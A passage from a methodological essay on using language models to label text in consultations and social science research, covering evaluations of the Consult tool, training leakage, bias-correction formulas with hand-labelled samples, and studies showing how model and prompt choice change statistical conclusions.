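The first test of Consult on a live consultation used responses about Scottish plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report in *Consult Evaluation* that six officials divided the responses between them. For each response, the officials saw the themes Consult had assigned and ticked or unticked boxes until they were satisfied. The evaluators treated these final choices as correct. If Consult assigned themes A and B and the official added C, that response got an F1 of 0.8.

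The average F1 was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.77, and the officials left 60% of the responses unchanged. The interval is narrow because there were thousands of responses, but it doesn't account for the fact that other officials might have ticked different boxes. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of responses.

Makinson and colleagues argue that the ranking of themes matters more for policy than the exact counts, and they found that the rankings barely changed. They published counts by theme for one question, which they chose because it had the fewest themes. These are four of its ten themes:

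| Theme | Consult's count | Officials' count | Times officials added it | Times officials removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 16 | 84 |
| B | 277 | 329 | 70 | 18 |
| C | 109 | 142 | 35 | 2 |
| D | 61 | 62 | 14 | 13 |

Consult's count for theme A was 27% too high by the officials' standard, and its counts for B and C were 16% and 23% too low. Its count for D was almost the same as the officials', but only because 14 additions nearly cancelled 13 removals. Consult ranked A first but the officials ranked B first, so someone who wanted to know the public's main argument would have got a different answer from each list. The evaluation describes the top three as unchanged, which is true of the set but not of the order. On four of the other five questions, one theme moved four or five places.

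Consult also marked only 47 responses as "Other", meaning that they didn't fit the list, while officials marked 793. About a third of the "Other" labels that officials added replaced Consult's label "No Reason Given", so without the officials' changes, the statistics would have counted some people who gave a reason as having given none. However, some of the officials' "Other" labels were mistakes, and the officials later felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of the rest.

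### Whether reviewers agree with Consult or start from it

In a later and much larger evaluation, 125 reviewers checked Consult's labels on 87,738 answers to 17 questions from a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on changes to disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that Consult's average F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, while two reviewers who checked the same answers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

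That conclusion is weaker than it looks because every reviewer started from Consult's labels. If Consult assigns labels A and B to a response, and one reviewer adds C while another adds D, each reviewer's list has an F1 of 0.8 against Consult's but only 0.67 against the other reviewer's. Consult agrees more with each reviewer than they do with each other because both edited its list. A hurried reviewer might also accept a label they wouldn't have chosen, and the median reviewer spent 19 seconds on an answer. These scores therefore can't show whether Consult is better than a single reviewer. Having reviewers label some answers without seeing Consult's choices would settle the question.

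The results for a related campaign are a reason for caution. Consult also labelled the answers that thousands of people gave to a separate survey by a campaigning website. In the first round, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, with a single reviewer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator calls these results encouraging, but the score nearly doubled between rounds, and some of that change probably came from the reviewing and not only from better labels.

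The Incubator tested whether errors differed between groups, which few such evaluations do. Reviewers changed Consult's labels on 27.0% of answers from people with a disability or health condition and on 27.6% of answers from people without one. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815, respectively. These results are good evidence that Consult's labels were about equally reliable overall for both groups. They don't rule out the hospital problem for a particular theme, because they combine all the themes and treat added and removed labels alike. Consult could overcount an argument in one group and undercount it in the other without any difference in these scores.

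The evaluation also shows that Consult assigned too few themes by its reviewers' standard. Reviewers in the main round added themes 19,047 times and removed them 6,498 times, so most counts were presumably too low before correction. But the Incubator published only how far themes moved in the rankings for each question, not an error rate for each theme, so readers can't use the evaluation to correct a particular count.

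### What the government published

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (October 2025) lists the ten most common themes for each question, with a count and a percentage. The second question asked how to support people who would lose Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, under stricter criteria. The most common theme, a call to keep the existing criteria, appeared in 5,917 responses, or 51.6%. The tables for the first four questions give percentages to one decimal place but no margin for labelling error.

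The department writes that the question received 12,526 responses, and 5,917 is 47.2% of that. But the table's percentages for this question imply a total of roughly 11,460, and the page doesn't explain the difference. The percentages for the first and third questions match their stated totals. The summary above the table says that over half of responses called for keeping the criteria, which is true only if the lower total is right.

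Labelling error could matter more. The evaluation's reviewers had checked fewer than half of the answers to this question, so many of the labels behind the 5,917 are probably Consult's, unchecked. If the count were as far off as those for themes A and B in Scotland, the correct share could be anywhere from 41% to 61%. The error may well be smaller, since Consult's labels needed fewer changes in this consultation and a call to keep the criteria is easy to recognise. But without an error rate for this theme, the count can't support a more precise share than "about half".

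People chose to write in, so the responses aren't a random sample of any group, and the usual margin of error wouldn't help. The percentage describes the responses, not the views of disabled people or the public.

The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult too and rounded its results to whole percentages. Of 361 written answers about what people most wanted from the water system, 19% mentioned nationalisation. The next four themes appeared in 16%, 11%, 10% and 9%. Rounding removes the needless decimal, but one percentage point is fewer than four answers, so relabelling a handful could reorder the last three themes. The commission reported high alignment between Consult and human reviewers in its note on method but gave no score.

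Officials in the Scottish evaluation said they would rather not check every response in future. They could check a random sample instead, which would save most of the checking time and provide an error rate for each common theme. Publishing those rates beside the counts would take almost no extra work.

### When the model also writes the list of themes

Counts also depend on which themes are on the list. During the Scottish test, officials split a theme covering all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into one theme for each. This replaced one large count with several small ones, although the responses themselves had not changed.

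In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) compared lists of codes that people and a model drew up independently for 903 answers to six open questions from a survey of PhD students in Europe. For each question, a person read the answers, invented codes for them and grouped the codes into broader themes, and GPT-5.4 did the same. The researchers measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often both coders put a pair of answers together or both kept it apart. The index is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

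Average agreement was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for themes, which the researchers regard as moderate. Agreement on codes ranged from 0.35, for the question about how to improve students' finances, to 0.85, for the question about anything else respondents wanted to add. The two questions with the most answers had the lowest scores, so the average for codes would be 0.56 instead of 0.61 if every answer counted equally.

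The paper compares these results with a figure of 0.68 for the human coders, which measures how well each person's themes matched that same person's codes. Only one person coded each question, so the study couldn't measure agreement between people. GPT-5.4 might match a coder as closely as a second person would, or much less closely. All the coders said that GPT-5.4's results reflected their own categories, but they said so after seeing those results.

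The index measures how answers are grouped, not the resulting counts, so two codings with a moderate score can still have quite different top answers. Suppose 100 students are asked what would help them most, and 40 mention money and 30 mention better supervision. A person who uses a single code for money reports it as the top answer, with 40%. A model that separates higher stipends (25 students) from lower fees (15) puts supervision first, with 30%. Both have read every answer correctly, and each percentage is exact for its own list of codes.

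## Economic estimates corrected with hand-labelled texts

The false gap between the two hospitals would disappear if somebody read a few hundred randomly chosen interviews from each, measured the model's errors in them and subtracted those errors from its figures. Economists have corrected faulty data this way for decades, and Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, show how to apply the method to text. They treat a language model as a black box, because developers rarely disclose their training data and benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a model will do on a new task. Researchers need to check different things depending on whether they want to predict an outcome or estimate a quantity.

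### Prediction and estimation

In a prediction problem, the model reads a text and forecasts something the researcher can look up, such as whether a nurse returned to the hospital within a year of the exit interview. The researcher can score the forecasts without labelling anything by hand. But if the model saw the texts or the outcomes in training, which Ludwig and colleagues call training leakage, the score will be too high.

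The paper tests for leakage using descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. GPT-4o predicted from the description alone whether each bill would pass, and was right 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Predicting failure every time would have scored higher, at 92.6% and 94.0%, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate. The paper nevertheless treats GPT-4o's scores as high.

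A second test gives better evidence. Given the first half of each bill's description, GPT-4o completed 344 descriptions word for word. It also completed 60 of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019 word for word, including one that ends with an analyst's new price target for a share, which would be hard to guess. GPT-4o still completed 330 descriptions and 73 headlines when told to ignore anything after the date of the text.

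The remedy is to test the model on texts it can't have seen, such as confidential documents or, if the model is openly available, texts written after its release. A random sample from a fixed collection also works, but only for conclusions about that collection.

In an estimation problem, the researcher has no outcome to look up and wants a figure such as the share of nurses who left because of their shifts. The researcher would trust a person's reading of each transcript but can't pay for thousands of readings, so the model labels the transcripts instead, and its errors carry over into the estimate. Ludwig and colleagues prove that only a model that makes no errors is safe to use for every question someone might try to answer with its labels.

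### How far results moved with the model and the prompt

To see how much this matters, Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, label financial headlines from 2019 as positive, negative or neutral news for the company. They gave each model nine prompts, which differed in the answer format, the role the model should play (such as "expert in finance") or whether it should think step by step. For each of the 45 combinations, they estimated how the label was related to the company's share return over the following days. The table gives the range of the middle 90% of the estimates, apparently in percentage points.

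| Label and period | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 1 day | −2.48 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| Positive, 10 days | −1.58 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Negative, 1 day | 0.09 | 0.86 | 3.47 |
| Negative, 10 days | −0.13 | 1.16 | 2.51 |

Two researchers could have run the same regression on the same headlines, with one reporting that shares fall by about 1.6 points in the ten days after good news and the other that they rise by 1.2.

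Bad news tends to go with higher returns, which looks odd. The regression also includes the model's rating of how strong the news was, so each figure applies to a headline with a strength of zero, which few headlines probably have. Models that use the strength scale differently will get different figures even if they agree on the labels. The table therefore probably overstates how much the models disagree about good and bad news, but a researcher who ran this regression would still have had to report one of these figures.

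The results for Congress were steadier. Four of the models labelled 10,000 bills by topic, and the researchers related the topic to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's voting record and the chamber where the bill began. The models labelled Democrats' bills as health more often than Republicans', by 0.3 to 1.6 points depending on the model and prompt. They labelled Senate bills as public lands more often than House bills, by a margin that ranged only from 2.5 to 3.6 points. The paper lists 15 pairs of topic and characteristic, and the middle 90% of estimates included both positive and negative values for only one of them. Changing the model or prompt often changed the size of a result but seldom its direction.

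For *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models score the same job tasks for exposure to language models, using the most common rubric. The average score differed 3.6-fold between models. When the researchers used the scores in a county-level analysis, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model had produced them.

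Ludwig and colleagues object to avoiding the problem by defining the construct as whatever GPT-4o produces with a given prompt. They argue that researchers would learn little if 60% of the combinations of model and prompt pointed one way and 40% the other, and that every new model would call for a new paper.

### The correction formula

The correction needs a validation sample. Suppose the researcher wants the share of texts with some property. Let *N* be the number of texts in the corpus and *n* the number labelled by hand. The average of the *n* human labels is already a fair estimate of the share, but chance affects which texts end up in the sample. The model's labels reveal part of that luck. If the model flags 16% of the sample but only 14% of the corpus, the sample probably contains too many true cases, and the researcher should lower the estimate a little:

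estimate = mean human label in the sample + *L* × (mean model label in the corpus − mean model label in the sample)

The number *L* sets how far the estimate moves in response to the model. The same formula in another order is

estimate = *L* × (mean model label over all *N* texts) + mean of (human label − *L* × model label) over the *n* hand-labelled texts

In this version, the first part is a cheap figure from the model and the second part measures how wrong it is.

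The estimate is centred on the same number however bad the model is. The sample is drawn at random from the corpus, so the model's average label in the sample, averaged over many such samples, equals its average in the corpus. The term multiplied by *L* is therefore zero on average, which leaves only the average human label. This is true even of a model that flags texts at random. The model's quality affects only the margin of error.

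### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 written comments from its staff, and a model flags 1,400 of them as reports of bullying. A person then reads 500 comments chosen at random. The model flagged 70 of these, 23 correctly and 47 wrongly, and missed 6 real reports, so 29 of the 500 report bullying.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's flags alone | 14.0% | ±0.7 |
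| Correction with *L* = 1 | 5.8% | ±2.8 |
| Hand labels alone | 5.8% | ±2.0 |
| Correction with *L* = 0.3 | 5.8% | ±1.8 |

The model's own figure has the narrowest margin but is more than twice as high as it should be. With *L* = 1, the correction adds the 6 missed reports and subtracts the 47 false ones, giving 14.0% + (6 − 47)/500, or 5.8%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) lists replacing the model's labels on the 500 comments with the human ones among the available methods. That would barely help here, because it would lower the count only from 1,400 to 1,359, or 13.6%, and leave the errors in the other 9,500 comments uncorrected.

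The margin for *L* = 1 comes from the differences between the human and model labels, which are +1 for 6 comments, −1 for 47 and 0 for the rest:

1.96 × √((53/500 − 0.082²) / 500) ≈ 0.028

The hand labels alone give

1.96 × √(0.058 × 0.942 / 500) ≈ 0.020

Using the model in full is worse than ignoring it here, because the 53 disagreements add more noise than the 29 true cases do.

The best *L* depends on how much more common reports of bullying are among flagged comments than among unflagged ones. In the sample, 33% of the 70 flagged comments report bullying, compared with 1.4% of the 430 unflagged ones, a difference of 0.31. Adjusting for the size of the corpus brings the best *L* to 0.30, so an extra flag should count as about 0.3 of a report. Setting *L* to 1 improves on the hand labels alone only if the best *L* is above 0.5.

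All three corrected figures are 5.8% because the model happened to flag 14% of both the sample and the corpus. If it had flagged 80 comments in the sample instead of 70, with the same 29 real reports, the estimate would have been 5.2% with *L* = 0.3 and 3.8% with *L* = 1.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation *r* between the model's labels and the human ones. If the corpus is much larger than the sample, and *L* has its best value,

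margin ≈ margin from hand labels alone × √(1 − *r*²)

In the example, *r* is 0.47, so the margin shrinks by only 12%. The model's 10,000 labels reduce it about as much as hand-labelling another 130 comments would. A better model might flag 600 comments in the corpus and 30 in the sample, with 3 false flags and 2 missed reports. Its correlation with the human labels would then be 0.91, and the margin would fall to about 1 point even with *L* = 1. Matching that with hand labels alone would take more than 2,000 of them. The margin would itself be uncertain, though, because it would be estimated from only five errors.

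*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found the same split between bias and precision when models simulated people's survey answers. A modest number of real answers removed much of the models' bias, even when the simulated answers correlated too weakly with the real ones to narrow the margin of error.

The model's errors distort estimates of rare categories most. In the example, the model catches 79% of real reports and wrongly flags 10% of other comments. At those rates it will overcount any category that makes up less than about a third of the corpus and undercount any that is more common. The two rates may not hold for next year's comments. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that rates from a convenient set of checked texts can differ from the rates in the corpus, for example if the most widely read posts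 are also the hardest to label.

### Testing the correction on bills

In a regression, the bias is the slope that a researcher gets by regressing the model's errors on the variable of interest. For the two hospitals, the model's average error was 0 points at the first and 8 points too high at the second. The slope of the errors is therefore 8 points, and subtracting it from the reported gap leaves the true gap of zero. (Ludwig and colleagues' printed formula has a plus sign here, but their text correctly tells the reader to subtract.)

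They tried this on the bills, which trained annotators had already sorted by topic. They drew 5,000 bills at random, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and ran the regression with and without the correction. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of model, prompt, topic and characteristic. A 95% interval should contain the answer from the human labels 95% of the time. The table gives the actual share for the median combination and the one at the 5th percentile.

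| Model | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, 5th percentile | Corrected, median | Corrected, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

The corrected intervals were slightly too narrow, but they were about equally good for every model. Without the correction, a "95%" interval could miss the right answer more than half the time, depending on the prompt. The newer GPT-5 nano did no better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Results were similar with only 125 hand-labelled bills.

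The corrected estimates also had smaller errors than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, in every combination. The paper's formula amounts to setting *L* to 1, so the smaller errors probably mean that the models label bill topics fairly accurately. With labels as poor as those in the bullying example, the formula would have done worse than the human labels alone.

The correction also makes it harder to get a preferred result by choosing a particular model or prompt, because every corrected estimate approximates the same human-labelled answer. A researcher could still run 45 corrected estimates and publish the most convenient one, but it would usually lie within the stated margin of error.

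### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

Two families of methods generalise this idea. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with an estimate from the model's labels, uses the hand-labelled texts to estimate its bias, and subtracts that bias, called the "rectifier". For a simple share, this is the formula above with *L* = 1. For a regression, it corrects the equations that determine the coefficients.

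Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, corrects each text's label instead. A small statistical model first learns to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. Call its prediction *g*. If *y* is the human label and *π* is the chance that the researcher picked this text for hand-labelling, then

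corrected label = *g* + (*y* − *g*)/*π* if a person read the text, and *g* otherwise

In the bullying example, *g* is about 0.33 for a flagged comment and 0.014 for an unflagged one, and *π* is 500/10,000, or 0.05. A flagged comment that nobody read gets 0.33. A flagged comment that a person read gets about 13.8 if it reports bullying and −6.2 if it doesn't. The last two values make no sense for a single comment, but the values for all the comments average 5.8%, and the researcher can use them in a regression as if they were human labels. In practice, the software learns the *g* for each text from other texts, so that a text's human label doesn't influence its own prediction.

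The method only requires the researcher to control *π*, know it and keep it above zero for every text. Labelling whichever comments look interesting breaks this rule, as does borrowing hand labels from another corpus.

Because *π* can vary, the researcher can label more texts where labels help most. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) criticises the simple random sample that Ludwig and colleagues recommend. If 13% of job postings belong to a category and the model misses 55% of those, 250 random labels will contain only about 18 misses, and the precision of the corrected result depends on those few. The paper recommends sampling flagged and unflagged texts separately within each group, and having people read them without knowing the outcome under study. In the bullying example, reading 200 flagged and 300 unflagged comments would cut the margin from 1.8 points to about 1.5. That margin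 is also rough, because the researcher would expect only about four missed reports among the 300.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning with hand labels alone on four sets of short texts, using labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and two smaller models. On average, prediction-powered inference came closer than hand labels alone to the estimate that expert labels for every text would have given, and design-based supervised learning usually came closer still. On a set of misinformation texts, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than prediction-powered inference and hand labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't find out why, so it is worth trying both methods. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large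 Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers software for such corrections.

### Letting stated confidence choose the texts

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* uses a method called confidence-driven inference. The language model labels each text and reports its confidence in the label, and people then label mostly the texts where that confidence is low. A small model is trained on the human labels to predict how often the language model errs at each level of confidence. A text's chance of being selected for human labelling depends on the predicted error, and each human label is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

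Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts, 2,000 with low confidence and 8,000 with high confidence, and gets 25% of the first group and 1% of the second wrong. The most efficient plan samples low-confidence texts at five times the rate of high-confidence ones, because the sampling rate should be proportional to the square root of the error rate. With 500 labels to spend, people would read about 280 low-confidence texts, each representing about 7, and about 220 high-confidence texts, each representing about 36. If errors are equally likely in either direction, the margin (with *L* = 1) is about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample of 500.

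The estimate stays unbiased however wrong the model's labels or confidence ratings are, because the weights correct for the uneven selection. Poor ratings can still make the estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample. If the two error rates in this example were swapped, so that the model made most of its errors on texts it was confident about, the margin of error would be 5.3 points, compared with 3.9 for a simple random sample.

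Discarding texts the model is unsure about, as in the Federal Reserve example, offers no such protection. Confidence-driven inference keeps every text and uses the model's confidence ratings only to choose which ones people should label.

### How many hand labels are enough

Published estimates of how many hand-labelled texts are needed range from 25 to more than 1,000. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) describes an early test of design-based supervised learning on 17 tasks. With 25 hand labels, the intervals contained the right share more than 86% of the time on every task. Ludwig and colleagues suggest 125 to 250 labels. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues started at 200 because the methods were unstable below that.

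The highest figure comes from a study by Eddie Yang and three co-authors. According to a reader's summary, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, they had 15 models relabel the data of 14 published political science papers and then reran the analyses. Yang (2025) wrote on social media when announcing the study that correction often widens the standard errors, and that it takes 600 to 1,000 or more hand labels to be worthwhile without losing too much precision. Another set of notes, *Bias Correction Requires 600–1000 Ground Truth Samples*, adds that correction with 200 to 400 labels could increase the total error. With few labels, the corrected standard errors were 4 to 10 times as large as the uncorrected ones. But the share of 95% intervals that contained the right answer rose from about 77% to about 95%.

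These figures conflict mostly because they measure different things. Yang and his co-authors compared corrected estimates with the model's uncorrected ones. By that comparison, a correction helps only when its standard error is smaller than the bias it removes. For a model as poor as the one in the bullying example, whose estimate was 8.2 points too high, a handful of labels would be enough. If the same model's errors left a bias of only 1 point, it would take about 430 labels, and for half a point about 1,700. Zephyr, which got the share of hateful tweets exactly right because its errors cancelled out, would have gained nothing from correction, but a researcher couldn't know that without hand labels.

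A few hundred hand-labelled texts seem to be enough for accurate margins of error in simple cases. Corrected standard errors look so large partly because the uncorrected ones are too small. *Large Language Model Hacking* reports that correction reduces false positives but misses more real effects. Regressions, rare categories and studies that combine sentence labels into a score for each speaker reportedly need more labels than estimating a simple share.

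*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements of the same texts instead of using hand labels. This requires an assumption about how the measurements' errors are related, which Ludwig and colleagues consider hard to justify when all the measurements come from language models.

All the other corrections assume that the human labels are correct. If a second reader had found 35 reports of bullying among the 500 comments instead of 29, the corrected share would have been 7.0% instead of 5.8%. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) shows that noisy human labels can pull a corrected regression towards the wrong value.

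## Thirty-seven annotation tasks repeated with 18 models

Ludwig and colleagues showed with financial headlines and congressional bills that a result can change with the model or the prompt. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, released in September 2025 and later revised, Joachim Baumann and six colleagues tested the same problem on a much larger scale. They had 18 models relabel the texts from 37 annotation tasks in 21 published social science studies, and counted how often the models' labels led to a different conclusion than the human labels did.

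The title alludes to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that comes from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

The study also reviewed 93 papers from 2022 to 2025 on labelling texts with language models. Eighty-five recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation. Only four of the 93 mentioned that labelling errors can lead to false conclusions in later statistical analysis.

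### How the test worked

The tasks ranged from detecting humour to classifying sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o, and the open ones had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each task had five to seven prompts, some from earlier studies and some that the researchers wrote or reworded. Altogether the models produced 13 million labels.

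To draw conclusions from the labels, the researchers divided each set of texts into two groups and tested whether a label was more common in one of them. For example, they compared Conservative with Labour manifestos, and tweets that contain the word "Trump" with tweets that don't. They tested 2,361 such hypotheses. They grouped the texts by information from the original data, such as the author's gender, for about half of the hypotheses and by keywords for the rest.

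For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two groups didn't really differ. Researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Baumann and colleagues treated the result from the human labels as the right answer and distinguished four ways a model's labels could contradict it. The table shows how often each occurred for the best model, one of the smallest, and labels picked at random.

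| Wrong conclusion | Meaning | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | Only the model's labels show a significant gap | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed effect | Only the human labels show a significant gap | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Wrong sign | Both show a significant gap, in opposite directions | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong size | Both show a significant gap in the same direction, but of different sizes | 41% off on average | 77% off on average | – |
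| Overall risk | Wrong size not counted | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses with no significant gap in the human labels and one for hypotheses with such a gap. The best models have an overall risk of about 31%, which means they give wrong conclusions for 31% of hypotheses only if half of the hypotheses have such a gap. Random labels have a risk of 53%, so the smallest models, at about 50%, were nearly useless for this purpose. The risk varied widely between tasks, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for judging ideology with some models.

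Yang and his co-authors got a similar figure from their 14 political science papers. According to a reader's notes, titled *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, 37% of the new estimates differed from the originals in sign or significance.

Errors in the size of a gap matter most for false precision. An average error of 41% would turn a gap of 10 points into one of about 6 or 14. When GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated gap was within 10% of the human figure only 2.7% of the time. A researcher who reports a gap of 9.7 points from such labels can't be confident even of the first digit.

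High accuracy didn't prevent these errors. On one task, some specifications had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was no lower on tasks where the human coders agreed more.

### Why borderline results flip

The models did worst on hypotheses where the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05. When that p-value was just above 0.05, so the right answer was "no significant gap", the models' labels produced a false positive nearly 70% of the time. Error rates stayed high further from the threshold too.

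Baumann and colleagues ran a regression to test what predicts a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15% of the variance. Of that explained variance, 57% came from whether the human labels showed a significant gap, 21% from the task, 8% from the model's accuracy and less than 1% from the type of prompt. The task therefore accounts for about 3% of all the variance and the model's accuracy for about 1%, far too little to predict which conclusions will be wrong.

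Prompt wording may still cause errors that the figure for prompts doesn't capture. The regression included only whether a prompt had examples and whether it was detailed or brief. If a rewording creates a false positive for one hypothesis and removes one for another, its average effect is zero.

The same reasoning resolves an apparent conflict with GABRIEL's prompt tests, in which reworded instructions mostly gave highly correlated scores. Suppose two hospitals, North and South, have 500 exit interviews each, and three wordings of a prompt flag the nurses who left because of their shifts:

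| Wording | Flagged at North | Flagged at South | Gap | p-value | Correlation with wording A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 5.0 points | 0.037 | 1 |
| B | 99 | 76 | 4.6 points | 0.056 | 0.99 |
| C | 100 | 90 | 2.0 points | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Wordings A and B disagree on only two interviews out of 1,000, but the gap is statistically significant with A and not with B. The gap's 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points with A and from −0.1 to 9.3 with B, so a reader who sees the intervals will learn the same thing from both. Baumann and colleagues' method would still count one of the two results as an error.

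Wording C changes the finding by flagging 15 more interviews at South and no more at North, which cuts the gap by more than half, although its labels still correlate at 0.95 with A's. Many of the errors near the 0.05 threshold are probably as trivial as the difference between A and B, but the large errors in effect size show that many other errors are not trivial.

Several researchers have tried to measure how much a prompt's wording matters before it affects a result. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) scores how stable a model's labels are across similar prompts. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a similar measure and recommends using the label that most of the prompts produce. A majority vote would remove the random differences between A and B, but it wouldn't help if most of the wordings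 tended to overcount at South, as C does.

The answer also depends on which prompts count as reasonable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that four wordings of a multiple-choice exam accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, which left many responses unfinished. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

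### Choosing a specification to get a result

Baumann and colleagues also checked how a dishonest researcher could change the results by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant gap in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For hypotheses with a real gap, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

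These figures depend on how many combinations there were to choose from. Each task had at least 90. If each combination were an independent test with a 5% chance of a false positive, 90 tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. The combinations aren't independent, since they all label the same texts, but the comparison shows why the figure is so close to 100%. The abstract attributes the problem to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the 94.4% comes from varying the model as well, and some of the models barely beat random labels. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible for 69.7% of hypotheses.

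A reader of the published article would see one model, one sensible prompt and one p-value, and could not tell how many other models and prompts the researcher had tried.

### Human labels as a remedy

Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using some human labels to reduce the errors. People labeled texts chosen at random, texts on which the model stated low confidence, or texts on which a small model predicted an error. The researchers then used only the human labels, replaced the model's labels with them on the same texts, or used them in a correction formula like those economists use. They also varied how they chose the model.

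Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones barely reduced false positives, which stayed at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and ignoring the model's lowered the rate to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, also with 100 human labels, reached the intended 5%. But the correction methods missed real gaps up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels did.

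With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. Ludwig and colleagues had found the opposite for congressional bills, probably because the models labelled those more accurately.

The test also favoured human labels. The correct answers came from human labels for all the texts, and the sample was drawn from those same labels, in some cases as much as 70% of them. A sample that large will usually agree with the whole. The researchers had also removed the texts on which human coders disagreed, so the sampled labels contained almost none of the errors that a new coder would make. For someone starting with unlabelled texts, 1,000 human labels would have a smaller advantage over a good model with a correction.

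### Margins of error that leave out the model and the prompt

A researcher can do everything honestly, use one specification and still publish a misleading margin of error. Messing splits the uncertainty in an average score into parts. Leaving out the terms for combinations of these factors, the variance of the average is

variance = *σ*²_text / *N* + *σ*²_prompt / *V* + *σ*²_model / *M*

where *N* is the number of texts, *V* the number of prompts, *M* the number of models, and each *σ* is the standard deviation that the factor causes. The usual margin of error includes only the first term, which is also the only one that shrinks as the corpus grows.

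Suppose that the average share over all reasonable specifications is 39%, and that a single specification is typically 1.4 points off. This is how often the usual 95% interval would contain the 39%:

| Texts | Stated margin | Intervals that contain 39% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 94% |
| 2,000 | ±2.1 points | 77% |
| 20,000 | ±0.7 points | 36% |

Messing found the same pattern in real data. He took 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and had three models judge them with five prompts each. With 100 matches, the usual interval from a single model and prompt contained the average of all 15 model-prompt combinations about as often as it should. With 2,000 matches, it did so only 78% of the time.

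In a benchmark that rates the safety of chatbots' answers, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Across the safety ratings and a set of political ratings, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so a stated margin of ±1 point should be between about ±2 and ±3.3.

Messing's wider interval measures how far an average would move if someone chose other models and prompts, not how far the average is from the truth. If all the models make the same mistake, the wider interval misses the right answer as well. MLCommons, which publishes the safety benchmark, paid for the work.

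### Repeats with newer models

The newest models in Baumann and colleagues' test date from 2025, and nearly all researchers now have access to better ones. The repeats with newer models are much smaller, and their results conflict.

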